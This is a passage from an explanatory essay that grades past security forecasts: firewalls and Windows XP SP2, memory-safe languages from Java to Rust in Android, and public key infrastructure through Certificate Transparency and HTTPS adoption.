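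In *Implementing a Distributed Firewall*, Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues, including Bellovin, wrote that the same trends threatened to make the conventional firewall "obsolete". That forecast failed, and by 2008 firewalls were everywhere, even on personal computers, according to Cobb's Blog. Companies still put them at the edge of their networks in 2025. The critics were right about the perimeter's weaknesses, but companies kept the firewall and added other defences.

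### Windows XP Service Pack 2

The idea of filtering on each computer reached ordinary users in a much simpler form. Microsoft included a firewall in Windows XP in 2001 but left it off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected Windows computers whose users' only mistake was not installing a patch. Microsoft then decided to ship XP with the firewall on, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft To Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003). Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security strategy and formerly the manager of Digital's cancelled VAX kernel, said the original choice had probably been right at the time.

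In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 (SP2), a large free update to Windows XP. According to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government alert, the firewall would be on in almost all configurations and would help protect users from worms. That April, a Symantec executive had forecast that such basic protections would take five or six years to become common on PCs (Broersma, *Windows to remain security risk for years to come*, 2004). This was too pessimistic for XP. Within a year Microsoft had distributed 218 million copies of SP2, equal to 59% of all XP installations, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (2005).

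Microsoft found that computers with SP2 were 13 to 15 times less likely to catch some of the most common malicious software than those with earlier versions of XP, according to InternetNews' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* (2005). Symantec, which sold competing security products, reported a sudden drop in scanning by bots, hijacked computers that search the internet for more victims. CRN's *Symantec* quoted the company as saying SP2 was probably responsible, along with patches and other measures. eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* also credited cheap home routers, which block most unrequested connections.

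The firewall's effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of SP2, which also turned on automatic updates and rewrote some of the code. The Zotob worm of August 2005 did great damage to unpatched Windows 2000 machines, while XP computers with SP2 were not open to remote attack (Naraine, 2005, *Zotob Worm Could Squirm on Windows XP*), but other changes in SP2 may explain that. In *Don't Toss That Personal Firewall*, Seltzer (2004) considered the firewall far from the most important part of SP2, but thought it would have prevented much of the damage from Blaster and two other big worms if Microsoft had turned it on from the beginning.

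Companies had been able to buy firewalls for a decade, and Windows XP had included one since 2001. But an optional firewall protects only people who know they need it, and Microsoft (2005) observed on a developer blog that people who don't know what a firewall is might not realize they need one. Turning the firewall on by default also avoided the problem that Wool measured. A home computer rarely needs to accept connections from strangers, so one simple policy, dropping any incoming traffic that the user's own programs did not request, suits nearly everyone. A company firewall needs dozens or hundreds of rules, which somebody has to write. Defaults also protect other people, because worms spread from the computers they have already infected.

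Offices benefited less because the default rules still accepted some connections from the same local network, so an infected laptop could attack other computers on it. By late 2012 the Conficker worm was typically spreading by guessing passwords, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising*.

Attackers also changed their methods. A browser that visits a malicious page opens the connection itself, so the firewall lets the reply in. Trojans, malicious programs that pose as harmless ones, rose from 8 of the 50 most frequently reported malicious programs in the first half of 2004 to 16 in the second, according to Symantec data in The Register's *Drive-by Trojans exploit browser flaws* (2005). Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report Volume VIII* (2005) described a general shift in attacks from the network perimeter to programs on users' computers.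 By the end of 2012, seven of the ten threats that company users met most often were web attacks. This is a clear case of displacement, although the increase in Trojans may have begun before many people had installed SP2.

### The firewall as a way in

Attackers have since returned to the perimeter, and they now target firewalls themselves, along with VPN appliances, which let staff reach the company network from outside over an encrypted connection. Specialists call both of these "edge devices." They have to face the internet, and they run complicated software with its own vulnerabilities. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) noted that attackers linked to China were increasingly choosing edge devices and other systems that can't run the usual software for detecting intruders. This was the danger in Ranum's single point of failure, and such an intruder may leave few of the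 traces he hoped for.

The 2025 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the edge-device vulnerabilities it tracked, despite considerable effort, according to SecurityWeek. In 20% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, close behind stolen credentials at 22%. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that exploitation had risen to 31% in the 2026 edition, making it the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. The breaches in that edition took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the latest AI models came out.

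Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on intrusions that Google's security consultants investigated in 2025, ranked exploits first for the sixth year running, at 32%. Exploits may have taken the lead so much earlier in Mandiant's figures than in Verizon's because Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, while Verizon combines data from many contributors.

These percentages cover vulnerabilities in every kind of system. Eclypsium, a security vendor, considered the growth in attacks involving network equipment the most important finding in Verizon's 2026 edition. In Mandiant's cases, however, the three vulnerabilities that attackers used most often to get in were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, according to SecurityWeek. Edge devices are an important way in, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the main one. Software like SAP's and Oracle's usually works over the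 web, so attacks on it can arrive in traffic that the firewall has to allow, as they could in the 1990s.

### Grades

The rating for the sellers' promise of a safe network is "not reduced", though no single data series covers 1994 to 2026. In the survey that Schneier reported, 70% of organisations called their internet connection a frequent point of attack in 2001, a share that had risen steadily for six years. Firewalls may still have stopped a great many attacks that nobody counted.

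"Reduced" is the safer grade for SP2. Microsoft's ratio alone would justify "ended", but the company was measuring its own product, and the ratio covers several kinds of malicious software, not only worms that connect to open services. Even if Microsoft overstated the ratio fourfold, the fall would still be about 70%. Microsoft had aimed only to reduce the damage from worms and viruses.

| Forecast | Scope | Grade | Deciding evidence |
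|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls make the internet safe for business (sellers, from 1994) | Networks behind a firewall | Not reduced | Internet attacks rose in surveys to 2001, and exploits were the leading way in by 2025 |
| No one can penetrate this firewall (Australian seller, 2001) | One product | Unscorable | No independent count of break-ins |
| Firewalls are obsolete (critics, by 1999) | Company networks | Failed, but names no class to grade | Companies still relied on them in 2025 |
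| SP2 will reduce the damage from worms (Microsoft, 2004) | Computers with SP2 | Reduced, with displacement to browsers | Infections 13 to 15 times less likely, by Microsoft's count |

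## Memory-safe programming languages, from 1995

Firewalls kept outsiders from reaching faulty programs but did not fix the faults. Many of those faults were buffer overflows, which are possible only in languages without memory safety. Memory safety is the property that a program cannot read or write memory outside the area allocated to it, or use that area after releasing it. Using a memory-safe language is structural prevention, a design that makes a class of flaw impossible or very hard to write, whereas testing and patching remove flaws one at a time.

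The Anderson panel warned of memory corruption in 1972, according to Bos in *Corrupted Memories of Memory Corruption*. In 1988 the Morris worm spread across the internet partly through a buffer overflow. By then C had become a standard language for operating systems, and neither C nor its successor C++ is memory-safe.

### Two mistakes with memory

A program's memory is like a row of numbered boxes, each holding one character or number. Suppose a login program reserves eight boxes for the user's name and uses the ninth to record whether the user has logged in, with 0 for no and anything else for yes.

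| What the user types | Boxes 1 to 8 | Box 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret | M a r g a r e t | 0 (not logged in) |
| Margarete | M a r g a r e t | e (logged in) |

In a buffer overflow, data runs past the space reserved for it in memory. For example, if a program reserves space for an eight-character name but the programmer forgets to enforce that limit, a ninth character can overwrite the next value in memory and log the user in without a password.

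A use-after-free happens when a program uses boxes of memory it has already given back for other data. It doesn't require oversized input. Suppose a program has a note that an administrator's details are in boxes 20 to 27. When the administrator logs out, the program gives those boxes back but, because of a programming mistake, keeps the note. The next visitor's message happens to go into the same boxes. If the program then follows the old note, it treats the visitor's text as the administrator's details.

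Bounds checks prevent the overflow. The language stores the size of each block of memory and compares it with the requested position before every access, so an attempt to write to box 9 stops the program with an error. An attacker can still use the overflow attempt to crash the program, but not to log in.

Garbage collection prevents use-after-free bugs. Programmers don't free memory themselves; instead, a background process finds the blocks that the program no longer references and frees only those. This takes time and memory, and Microsoft (2019) explained that operating-system kernels and similar software can't spare either.

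Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, leaves that work to the compiler. Each block of memory has one owner, a variable in the program, and Rust gives the block back when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the block, but the compiler rejects any program in which a loan could outlast the owner. In the example, the compiler would report an error about the old note before the program ran. Rust also has bounds checks. Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler cannot check, and programmers have to put these in sections of code marked "unsafe".

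None of this prevents SQL injection, which involves no misuse of memory.

### Java and the virus-free system

Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, released Java in mid-1995. Java has bounds checks and garbage collection, and it doesn't let programmers calculate memory addresses. Its main attraction was the applet, a small program that a visitor's browser downloads from a web page and runs. Because users had no reason to trust a program from an unknown website, Sun had to explain why applets would be harmless.

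*The Java Language* (Sun Microsystems, 1995) said that Java made possible "virus-free, tamper-free systems". It argued that a program that cannot forge a memory address cannot reach data that belongs to others, which "closes the door on most activities of viruses". *The Java Language Environment* (Gosling and McGilton, 1995), a white paper published that October, promised applications that "can't be invaded from outside". McManis (1995), a Sun engineer, was more careful on a mailing list. Asked whether writing malicious Java code was impossible, McManis answered, "We think so, for some definition of 'malicious'", and added that an applet could certainly display something rude.

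Three researchers at Princeton University tested the promise. *Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser* (Wallach and Dean, 1995) reported several attacks on Sun's browser. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) extended the work to Netscape Navigator, the leading browser of the time.

Some of the flaws found in Java were ordinary buffer overflows. Sun had written Java's runtime, the software that runs Java programs, in C, and early versions copied text into fixed-size blocks of memory without checking the text's length. Sun fixed the runtime but overlooked one of the accompanying tools.

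Other flaws were in the sandbox, the set of restrictions on what an applet may do. An applet was supposed to connect only to the computer it came from. To enforce this, the browser looked up the addresses of that computer and the one it was connecting to, and allowed the connection if any of them matched. But the attacker controlled the directory that answered one of these lookups, and could list the victim's address beside their own. An applet running in an employee's browser could therefore attack machines behind the company's firewall, and the researchers built one that did so.

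The most serious attack used bytecode, the compact form into which a Java compiler translates a program. The browser checks bytecode again before running it, but the check accepted some that the Java language forbade. An applet could use such bytecode to make two parts of Java treat the same object as different types of data, and then read or change nearly any variable, including those of the component that enforced the sandbox.

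Programmers who wrote normal Java could not create a buffer overflow. Sun's browser, HotJava, was written in Java, and Dean and colleagues considered its Java code free of the memory errors that Netscape's code might contain. But this protection depended on underlying C code and on a bytecode check that hostile programmers could get past. The researchers also criticised Java for not precisely defining its types, on which its security depended. They found weaknesses in the sandbox on all three requirements that Anderson's panel had set for a security kernel. They concluded that Java in its current form "cannot easily be made secure", though they suspected that its competitors would have done no better under the same scrutiny.

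By 2013 attackers favoured Java as a way into computers. Cisco (2014), the maker of network equipment, reported that Java accounted for 91% of the compromises that one of its products detected. Its summary overstated this as "91 percent of web exploits", because the chart covered only Java, Adobe Reader and three Microsoft Office programs. In Cisco's separate count of malicious software on the web, Java's share was between 5% and 14% a month. Cisco nonetheless called Java the most frequently exploited target on the web, and found that 76% of companies using its products still ran Java 6, which no longer received public fixes.

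Attacks on Java declined the next year. Cisco counted 54 urgent new Java vulnerabilities in 2013 and 19 in 2014, and only one of the ten most exploited vulnerabilities of 2014 involved Java. Cisco credited work on removing flaws, browsers that blocked old versions, and a new version that asked users before running anything. These measures restricted access to the runtime and did not depend on memory safety.

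### Add-on defences for C and C++

While Sun offered a new language, other researchers tried to protect existing C programs. When a C program starts a subroutine, it stores a return address, the place in the code to go back to afterwards. The typical attack of the 1990s used an overflow to replace that address, so the program went to the attacker's instructions instead.

StackGuard, an addition to a C compiler, put a random number called a canary next to each return address. An overflow that reached the address would normally change the canary first, so the program checked it before returning and stopped if the canary had changed. Users only had to recompile their programs. In their 1998 paper *StackGuard*, Cowan, Pu and colleagues wrote that the technique "virtually eliminates buffer overflow vulnerabilities" with a modest loss of speed.

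Critics had already answered this in December 1997, when Crispin Cowan announced StackGuard on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security specialists. Newsham (1997) replied the next day that it protected only the return address. An overflow can also do harm by changing other data, like the login record in the Margarete example. "You reduced, but did not eliminate" the problem, he wrote, and he expected such tools to hold off attackers until they became more sophisticated. Steven Bellovin, the firewall designer, recalled that the first security flaw of this type he knew of was in an early version of Unix, where the "logged in" marker was stored next to the memory for typed input. StackGuard would not have detected that attack. Cowan (1997) agreed that the tool didn't remove the problem entirely, but said it stopped most of the previous year's attacks that he had been able to test.

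Two more defences became standard. Non-executable memory stops the processor from running instructions stored in areas meant for data, including any an attacker has sent as input. Address randomisation puts the parts of a program in different places each time it starts, so an attacker doesn't know where they are. Bos's history lists published ways round each of them. In August 1997 Solar Designer, the author of a patch that made part of Linux's memory non-executable, showed how to get past such protection by reusing code already in the program. By 2001 another hacker had developed the idea into a general method.

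*SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, explained why the add-on defences kept failing. It divided an attack into steps, from the first faulty use of memory to the attacker's goal. Each defence in common use blocked one of the later steps, so attackers could take another route, and real attacks had defeated all of them. The survey described Chrome as one of the most secure browsers written in C++, yet contestants broke into it four times in hacking contests in 2012. Only memory safety would stop attacks at the first step, but existing ways of adding it to C programs were too slow or broke too much software. The survey also dismissed rewriting everything in a safe language as unrealistic, because there were billions of lines of C and C++ and some programs needed low-level control.

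Later counts from two large companies support the survey. About 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed and entered in the CVE catalogue were memory-safety problems, and the company wrote in July 2019 that this proportion had hardly changed for over a decade, despite training, code review and tools. *Memory safety*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, also classed 70% of 912 serious flaws since 2015 as memory-safety problems. Half of those memory-safety flaws, about 320, were use-after-free errors. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) described the browser's main defences, sandboxing and fuzzing, as "reaching their limits".

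The defences may have helped even though the figure stayed at 70%, because they make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it from the program. Miller (2020), a Microsoft security engineer, reported that exploitation had become more expensive and broad attacks uncommon. When attackers did exploit a vulnerability, they were most likely to use it first as a zero-day against selected targets. Well-funded attackers could still get through, but ordinary users were safer than before.

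### Why old code gets safer

Szekeres and colleagues treated safe languages as a matter of rewriting old programs. Around 2019 the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began using them mainly for new code and left most of the old code alone. This can improve security even though millions of lines of C and C++ stay in use. People keep finding and fixing flaws in the old code, so it becomes safer with age as long as nobody adds new ones.

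In 2024 Google set out the arithmetic. If the average flaw survives for L years before someone finds it, the density of flaws in code that is t years old is

density(t) = density(0) × e^(−t/L)

In Android and Chrome, new code had 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, which fits an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, since e^(5/2.5) is about 7.4. Alexopoulos and colleagues' 2022 study of open-source software, which Google cited, gives a ratio of 3.4, or an average lifetime of about 4.1 years.

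Suppose a company writes C++ that adds 100 memory flaws a year, and people find and fix 100 a year. If each flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, the code always holds about 250 undiscovered flaws. If the company then writes all new code in a memory-safe language and leaves the old code as it is, it stops adding memory flaws, and people find fewer each year as the 250 run out.

| Years after the switch | Flaws found per year, average lifetime 2.5 years | Flaws found per year, average lifetime 4.1 years |
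|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 67 | 78 |
| 3 | 30 | 48 |
| 5 | 14 | 29 |
| 6 | 9 | 23 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |

This class of flaws shrinks by 90% in about six years assuming the shorter lifetime, and in about ten assuming the longer one, even if nobody rewrites old code. Real companies switch gradually, but Google's simulation assumed a ten-year changeover in a code base that doubled every six years. The yearly number of flaws still dropped sharply while the amount of unsafe code was growing.

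Researchers can measure lifetimes only for flaws that have been found. A flaw still undiscovered after twenty years is missing from the data, so the real average may be longer. The calculated decay also depends on people continuing to search with the same effort and methods. If AI tools find memory errors that earlier methods missed, the yearly count will rise for a while even though the code is getting safer.

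### Android from 2019 to 2025

According to Google, memory-safety problems made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that in 2025 the share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

Memory-safety vulnerabilities' share of the total also depends on how many vulnerabilities of other classes there are, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News reported 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024. Google itself projected 36 for 2024 from 27 in the first nine months. Dividing the counts by the shares gives rough totals for all classes.

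| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities | 223 | 36 (projected) |
| Their share of the total | 76% | 24% |
| All vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 293 | about 150 |
| Other vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 70 | about 114 |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by 84% and their share fell by 68%, so in this case the share understates the improvement. In 2023, Google's share fell even though the number rose slightly, so the share made that year look better than the number did. Google attributed the rise to an unusually large number of reports that year.

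Vulnerabilities of other kinds increased by more than half between 2019 and 2024. Android grew in those years, and researchers who found fewer memory errors may have looked for other flaws instead. Some attackers may also have switched to other flaws, but these figures count flaws, not attacks, so they can't show whether that happened. Google argued that the remaining flaws were less dangerous on average, because attackers exploit memory errors more often and can more often exploit them remotely.

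The 2025 share alone doesn't show how far the count fell. If the number of other vulnerabilities stayed at about 114, a share under 20% means at most 28 memory-safety vulnerabilities, a fall of at least 87% since 2019. A 90% fall would mean 22 or fewer, a share of about 16%.

An 84% fall in five years is nearly as fast as the 86% fall in the example, where the company switched languages overnight. But Android's programmers were still adding about as much C++ as Rust in 2024, so something besides the change of language probably contributed. Google mentioned its parallel work on making the old code safer.

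### The thousandfold claim and a near miss

Vander Stoep, an engineer on Google's Android team, also compared Rust directly with C and C++. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical rate for C and C++ was close to 1,000 per million. Vander Stoep called this a reduction of more than a thousandfold, and the two rates differ by a factor of about 5,000.

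One flaw is a very small sample, and the Rust code is young, so some of its flaws may not have been found yet. Allowing for both still leaves a large gap. Even if the true average were as high as five or six, chance could produce a single discovery. If also only a third of the flaws have been found so far, the total might be about 17, or 3.4 per million lines, which is still about 300 times lower than for C and C++. Google is measuring its own work, but an error would have to be enormous to cancel such a gap.

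The single flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. The Hacker News reported that it was in unsafe Rust and could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google found it before any public release and gave it a CVE number only so that the fix would get priority. The flaw would not have been exploitable anyway, because Scudo, Android's memory allocator, surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible guard pages, and an overflow that reaches one crashes the program. Add-on defences of this kind had failed as a complete solution for C, but here one would have stopped a rare mistake that Rust had let through.

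Some programmers had suspected that unsafe Rust might be at least as faulty as C. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many flaws per line as C and C++, they alone would contain about 200. Vander Stoep offers three explanations: an unsafe block switches off only some of Rust's checks, programmers keep such blocks small and separate, and reviewers look at them more closely.

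Rust also seems to have saved Google's programmers time. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Programmers may have picked Rust for easier jobs, and comparing changes by size doesn't rule that out. But the high-security systems of the 1980s failed because they were late and expensive, and Android's programmers had no such reason to avoid Rust. In the first three quarters of 2025, they added slightly more Rust than C++ to the code that Google writes itself.

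Other software is much further behind. Android's Linux kernel had only just received its first Rust driver for commercial use, and most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024. Safe languages also can't fix hardware flaws. Bos's history includes Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly reads one part of a memory chip until stored values change in the part next to it. This can affect even a program that obeys every rule of its language.

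### Grades

Gosling and McGilton wrote that Java's handling of memory "eliminates entire classes of programming errors", and this is true of code written in Java, apart from any C code that it calls. This judgment rests on the design of the language, since nobody counted errors. The Java papers also promised virus-free systems, and that promise failed. Before applets, web pages did not normally send programs to visitors' browsers, so Java opened a route for attackers that had hardly existed.

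StackGuard's grade is for vulnerabilities, the word Cowan and colleagues used. Its grade for successful attacks would probably be better, but Miller's evidence does not include a figure for those.

The Android record starts in 2019, when the team changed its practice. Google published its full argument only in 2024, after most of the fall in memory-safety vulnerabilities, so the forecast is less impressive than the result. If the count kept falling at its 2019 to 2024 average of about 31% a year, it would be 25 in 2025 and 17 in 2026, and 2026 would be the first year to qualify as "ended". The surge in disclosures of all kinds makes 2026 a difficult year for this test.

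| Forecast | Scope | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java makes virus-free, tamper-free systems possible (Sun, 1995) | Computers running Java | Not reduced | Java was the web's most exploited target in 2013, by Cisco's data |
| Java eliminates whole classes of memory error (Gosling and McGilton, 1995) | Code written in Java | Ended, by design | The language gives no way to write them |
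| StackGuard virtually eliminates buffer overflow vulnerabilities (Cowan and colleagues, 1998) | Recompiled C programs | Not reduced | The flaws stay in the program, and memory errors were still about 70% of Microsoft's CVEs in 2019 |
| Rewriting C and C++ programs in safe languages is unrealistic (Szekeres and colleagues, 2013) | All such programs | Held so far, but names no class to grade | Most of Android's code was still unsafe in 2024 |
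| Safe languages will do what tools and training could not (Microsoft, 2019) | None stated | Unscorable | No date |
| Writing new code in safe languages drains the class (Android team, from 2019) | Android's published vulnerabilities | Reduced | 223 in 2019, about 36 in 2024 |

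## Public key infrastructure, from the mid-1990s

A program with no memory errors can still send a customer's card number to the wrong computer, or over a network where strangers can read it. In the late 1990s, sellers and market analysts forecast that public key infrastructure (PKI) would solve both problems. PKI is the system of certificates and issuing authorities that ties cryptographic keys to names.

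### One web connection

When a customer in a café visits shop.example, the data crosses the café's wireless network and the equipment of several telecoms companies. Anyone who controls part of that route can copy or change the data. Encryption prevents this, but until the 1970s both sides had to agree on a secret key beforehand, which strangers can't do safely.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a way round the problem, in which each person has two related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anybody. The owner signs data with the private key, and anybody can check the signature with the public key.

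A small example shows how RSA, a widely used scheme of this kind, works. The shop's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the shop calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The browser checks the signature by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves the original 4. An attacker who wants the private key has to find the prime factors of 33, which are 3 and 11, and calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The private key is the number that, when multiplied by 3, gives a result that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. That number is 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. Factoring 33 is easy, but the number to be factored in a real RSA key normally has more than 600 digits.

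The browser also has to know that the public key belongs to the shop, because an impostor on the café's network could send their own key. Loren Kohnfelder, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed certificates as a remedy in 1978, according to *Conventional Public Key Infrastructure* (Clarke, 2000). Kohnfelder's certificate was a short record containing a name and a public key, signed by somebody the reader already trusted. On the web, certificate authorities sign the certificates, and every browser comes with a list of the authorities it accepts.

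The connection then goes like this:

1. The shop's server sends its certificate, which contains the name shop.example, the shop's public key, an expiry date and an authority's signature.
2. The browser checks that the name matches what the customer typed, that the date has not passed, and that the signature leads back to an authority on its list.
3. The server signs some fresh data from this connection. An impostor who had merely copied the certificate could not do that without the private key.
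4. The browser and the server agree on a new secret key and use it to encrypt everything that follows.

If a thief steals the shop's private key, the authority has to revoke the certificate, meaning cancel it before it expires, and browsers have to find out.

### The year of PKI

Berinato (2002) complained in *Only Mostly Dead*, a mock obituary in a magazine for chief information officers, that every year since 1997 had been the "year of PKI". Promoters had praised PKI as "high-tech bug spray" against viruses in 1997, as the safest way to shop online in 1999, and as perfect for wireless devices in 2000. VeriSign, which sold certificates, told businesses in its white paper *Public-Key Infrastructure* that running critical applications securely over the internet "requires" a PKI.

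Analysts forecast rapid growth in sales. The Irish Times' *E-commerce to expand despite security issues* reported that analysts at a Dublin conference in late 1999 unanimously expected wide adoption within two years. The Aberdeen Group put the market at $630 million and forecast $2.2 billion for 2003. IDC, another research company, estimated the 1999 market at only $281 million but forecast $3 billion for 2004, according to ITWeb's *Public key infrastructure's time has come* (2000). The two companies' estimates of the current market differed by a factor of more than two, which suggests that the forecasts were not made with much care. In Computerworld's *RSA Event Focuses on PKI* (2000), an analyst at Frost and Sullivan said that the industry would "explode" now that managers had stopped worrying about the year-2000 bug.

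These were forecasts about sales, and the security benefits that were supposed to drive the sales amount to four separate claims:

- PKI would stop eavesdroppers from reading or altering data on its way across the internet.
- It would prove who people and companies were online. Clarke described a conventional wisdom that shops and customers would both have to identify themselves before electronic commerce could fulfil its potential.
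- It would secure email. IDC listed secure messaging among the uses that were moving PKI out of the trial stage.
- It would produce digital signatures that nobody could later deny having made.

Utah and Washington passed laws that gave legal force to signatures made with certified keys, and on 30 June 2000 President Clinton signed a federal law on electronic signatures. When Clinton signed, a US Postal Service manager who had recommended investing in PKI ten years earlier was still waiting for the investment to pay off, according to *PKI Starts to Deliver* (Chen, 2001).

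By 2002 Entrust, a leading PKI seller, had removed the term "PKI" from its website. Lopez, Oppliger and Pernul wrote in *Why have public key infrastructures failed so far?* (2005) that only a few companies were making a profit from PKI and that many certificate authorities had closed. Switzerland's main certificate authority went out of business in 2001, and a group of companies that tried to design a viable replacement concluded that it was very hard to make a living from certificates.

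### Cost, names, revocation and liability

Berinato blamed the sellers. They had not agreed on standards, so one company's certificates could crash another's email program, and they made customers buy large stocks of certificates before the systems worked. Running costs were high too. *PKI considered harmful* (2008) cited a US government scheme that charged agencies up to $18 to issue a certificate and between 40 cents and $1.20 per use. Signing 20 emails a day for 250 working days would have cost an agency between $2,000 and $6,000 a year per official. The scheme's managers said it would probably not be worth using for ordinary email.

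Matching names to people was harder than expected. Peter Gutmann of the University of Auckland called this the "Which John Smith?" problem. The standard certificate format came from a 1980s plan for a worldwide directory, run by telephone monopolies, that would give everyone a unique name. Nobody built the directory. In *PKI*, Gutmann described a project that found people with the same first, middle and last names in the same department, and added the last four digits of each person's social security number. This made the names unique, but outsiders couldn't look anyone up because they didn't know the digits.

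A certificate authority also had to check applicants' identities. In *Ten Risks of PKI* (2000), Carl Ellison of Intel and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described a credit bureau that hoped to do this with its huge database on individuals. Such a check depends on facts known only to the applicant and the checker, but credit bureaus sell their facts to anyone who pays. Ellison and Schneier considered PKI "oversold" and pointed out that online shops were doing good business with customers who had no certificates.

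Revocation hardly worked. Authorities published lists of cancelled certificates, which Gutmann compared to the booklets of cancelled card numbers that credit card companies sent to shops in the 1970s. The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson had 60,000 certificate users, and its list grew to over a megabyte in the first year. Checking one certificate meant downloading the whole list, so the company issued a new list only once a week, which could give a thief several days to use a stolen key. One widely used program stalled for a minute at every operation while it looked for a list, then continued without one. A newer method let programs check one certificate at a time, but a "good" response meant only that the authority knew of no cancellation.

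Liability put off ordinary users. Ellison and Schneier warned that under the Utah and Washington laws, customers could be responsible for an order signed with their private key, even if a virus on their computer had signed it. By contrast, a customer who disputed a credit card order placed by telephone could leave the merchant to prove it. People would have been paying for a certificate that took away that protection. Clarke, who had supervised a study of whether consumers could protect private keys on ordinary computers, concluded that the keys remained exposed to theft and misuse.

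Certificate authorities risked very little. When Gervase Markham, who worked on the Mozilla browser, asked the certificate seller GoDaddy whether it had ever paid out under its warranty, it said no and that the warranty was "really there just to reassure you". The shop buys the certificate, so the customers who rely on it normally have no contract with the authority.

### Diffie's defence

These critics disagreed about whether PKI could recover. Lopez and colleagues thought the main obstacle was economic. Few people would buy certificates until applications used them, and few developers would write such applications until people had certificates. Sellers could in principle overcome this. Gutmann objected to the design itself, because most buyers did not need general-purpose proof of identity, and waiting would not change that.

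In an April 2005 interview, Diffie called widespread use of PKI "inevitable" and said that people would one day look back and try to work out which year had been the year of PKI. He attributed its slow growth to a lack of common standards and investment. Financial Cryptography's *PKI News* (2005), a blog post about the interview, argued that PKI's designers had started from ideas instead of needs. A reader asked how PKI could be called a failure when every visit to a secure web page used it. The blogger answered that secure browsing was still too much trouble to set up, and that every graphical email program could already encrypt mail with certificates but nobody used the feature.

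Hellman, Diffie's co-inventor, was more specific about what was missing: he told Chuck Miller, in *The key*, that encryption had to be "integrated, automatic and transparent", so that users would not have to install it, ask for it or know it was happening. Lopez and colleagues likewise expected certificates to spread inside other products, where users would not notice them.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

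Web encryption does not protect users if an attacker can get a false certificate for the site. Browsers trust every certificate authority on their list equally, so Gutmann warned that any site was only as safe as the least trustworthy authority. Netscape 6 came with nearly a hundred authorities, and turning them all off took about 600 mouse clicks.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one valid for Google's sites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept the Gmail connections of people in Iran, and most browsers accepted it. The fraud came to light because Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities Google used, a protection that few other sites had. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

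Google engineers responded with a system called Certificate Transparency. Authorities add the certificates they issue to public logs. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis et al., 2026) describes these logs as append-only, meaning that nobody can remove an entry. Browsers can reject a certificate that carries no proof of logging, and the owner of shop.example can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs can't prevent a false certificate, but an attacker who uses one now risks discovery. In June 2026, *Top 1 Million Analysis* (Helme, 2026) found embedded proof of logging on 657,853 of the most popular websites, practically every surveyed site that had a certificate.

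### Free certificates and encrypted pages

In 2015, a decade after Diffie's interview, Chrome users still loaded most pages without encryption. Many shops had encrypted only the payment page, because encryption put too much load on their servers. The encrypted share then rose quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's figures for Chrome. The Firefox figures below come from Mozilla's public data. They were reported by Willison (2025) for 2016 and 2025, by the WebmasterWorld forum administrator "engine" (2017) in *Over 50pct of Web Pages Loaded by Firefox are Using HTTPS*, by Online Tech Tips (2018), and by Tech Newsday in *Let's Encrypt issues three billionth certificate* for 2022.

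| Date | Encrypted share of page loads, Firefox | Encrypted share of page loads, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | 30–45% |
| Start of 2016 | 39% | |
| February 2017 | just over 50% | |
| September 2018 | 75% | |
| About 2020 | about 80% | 95–99% |
| November 2022 | 82% | |
| Late 2025 | about 80% | 97% to over 99% (public sites only) |

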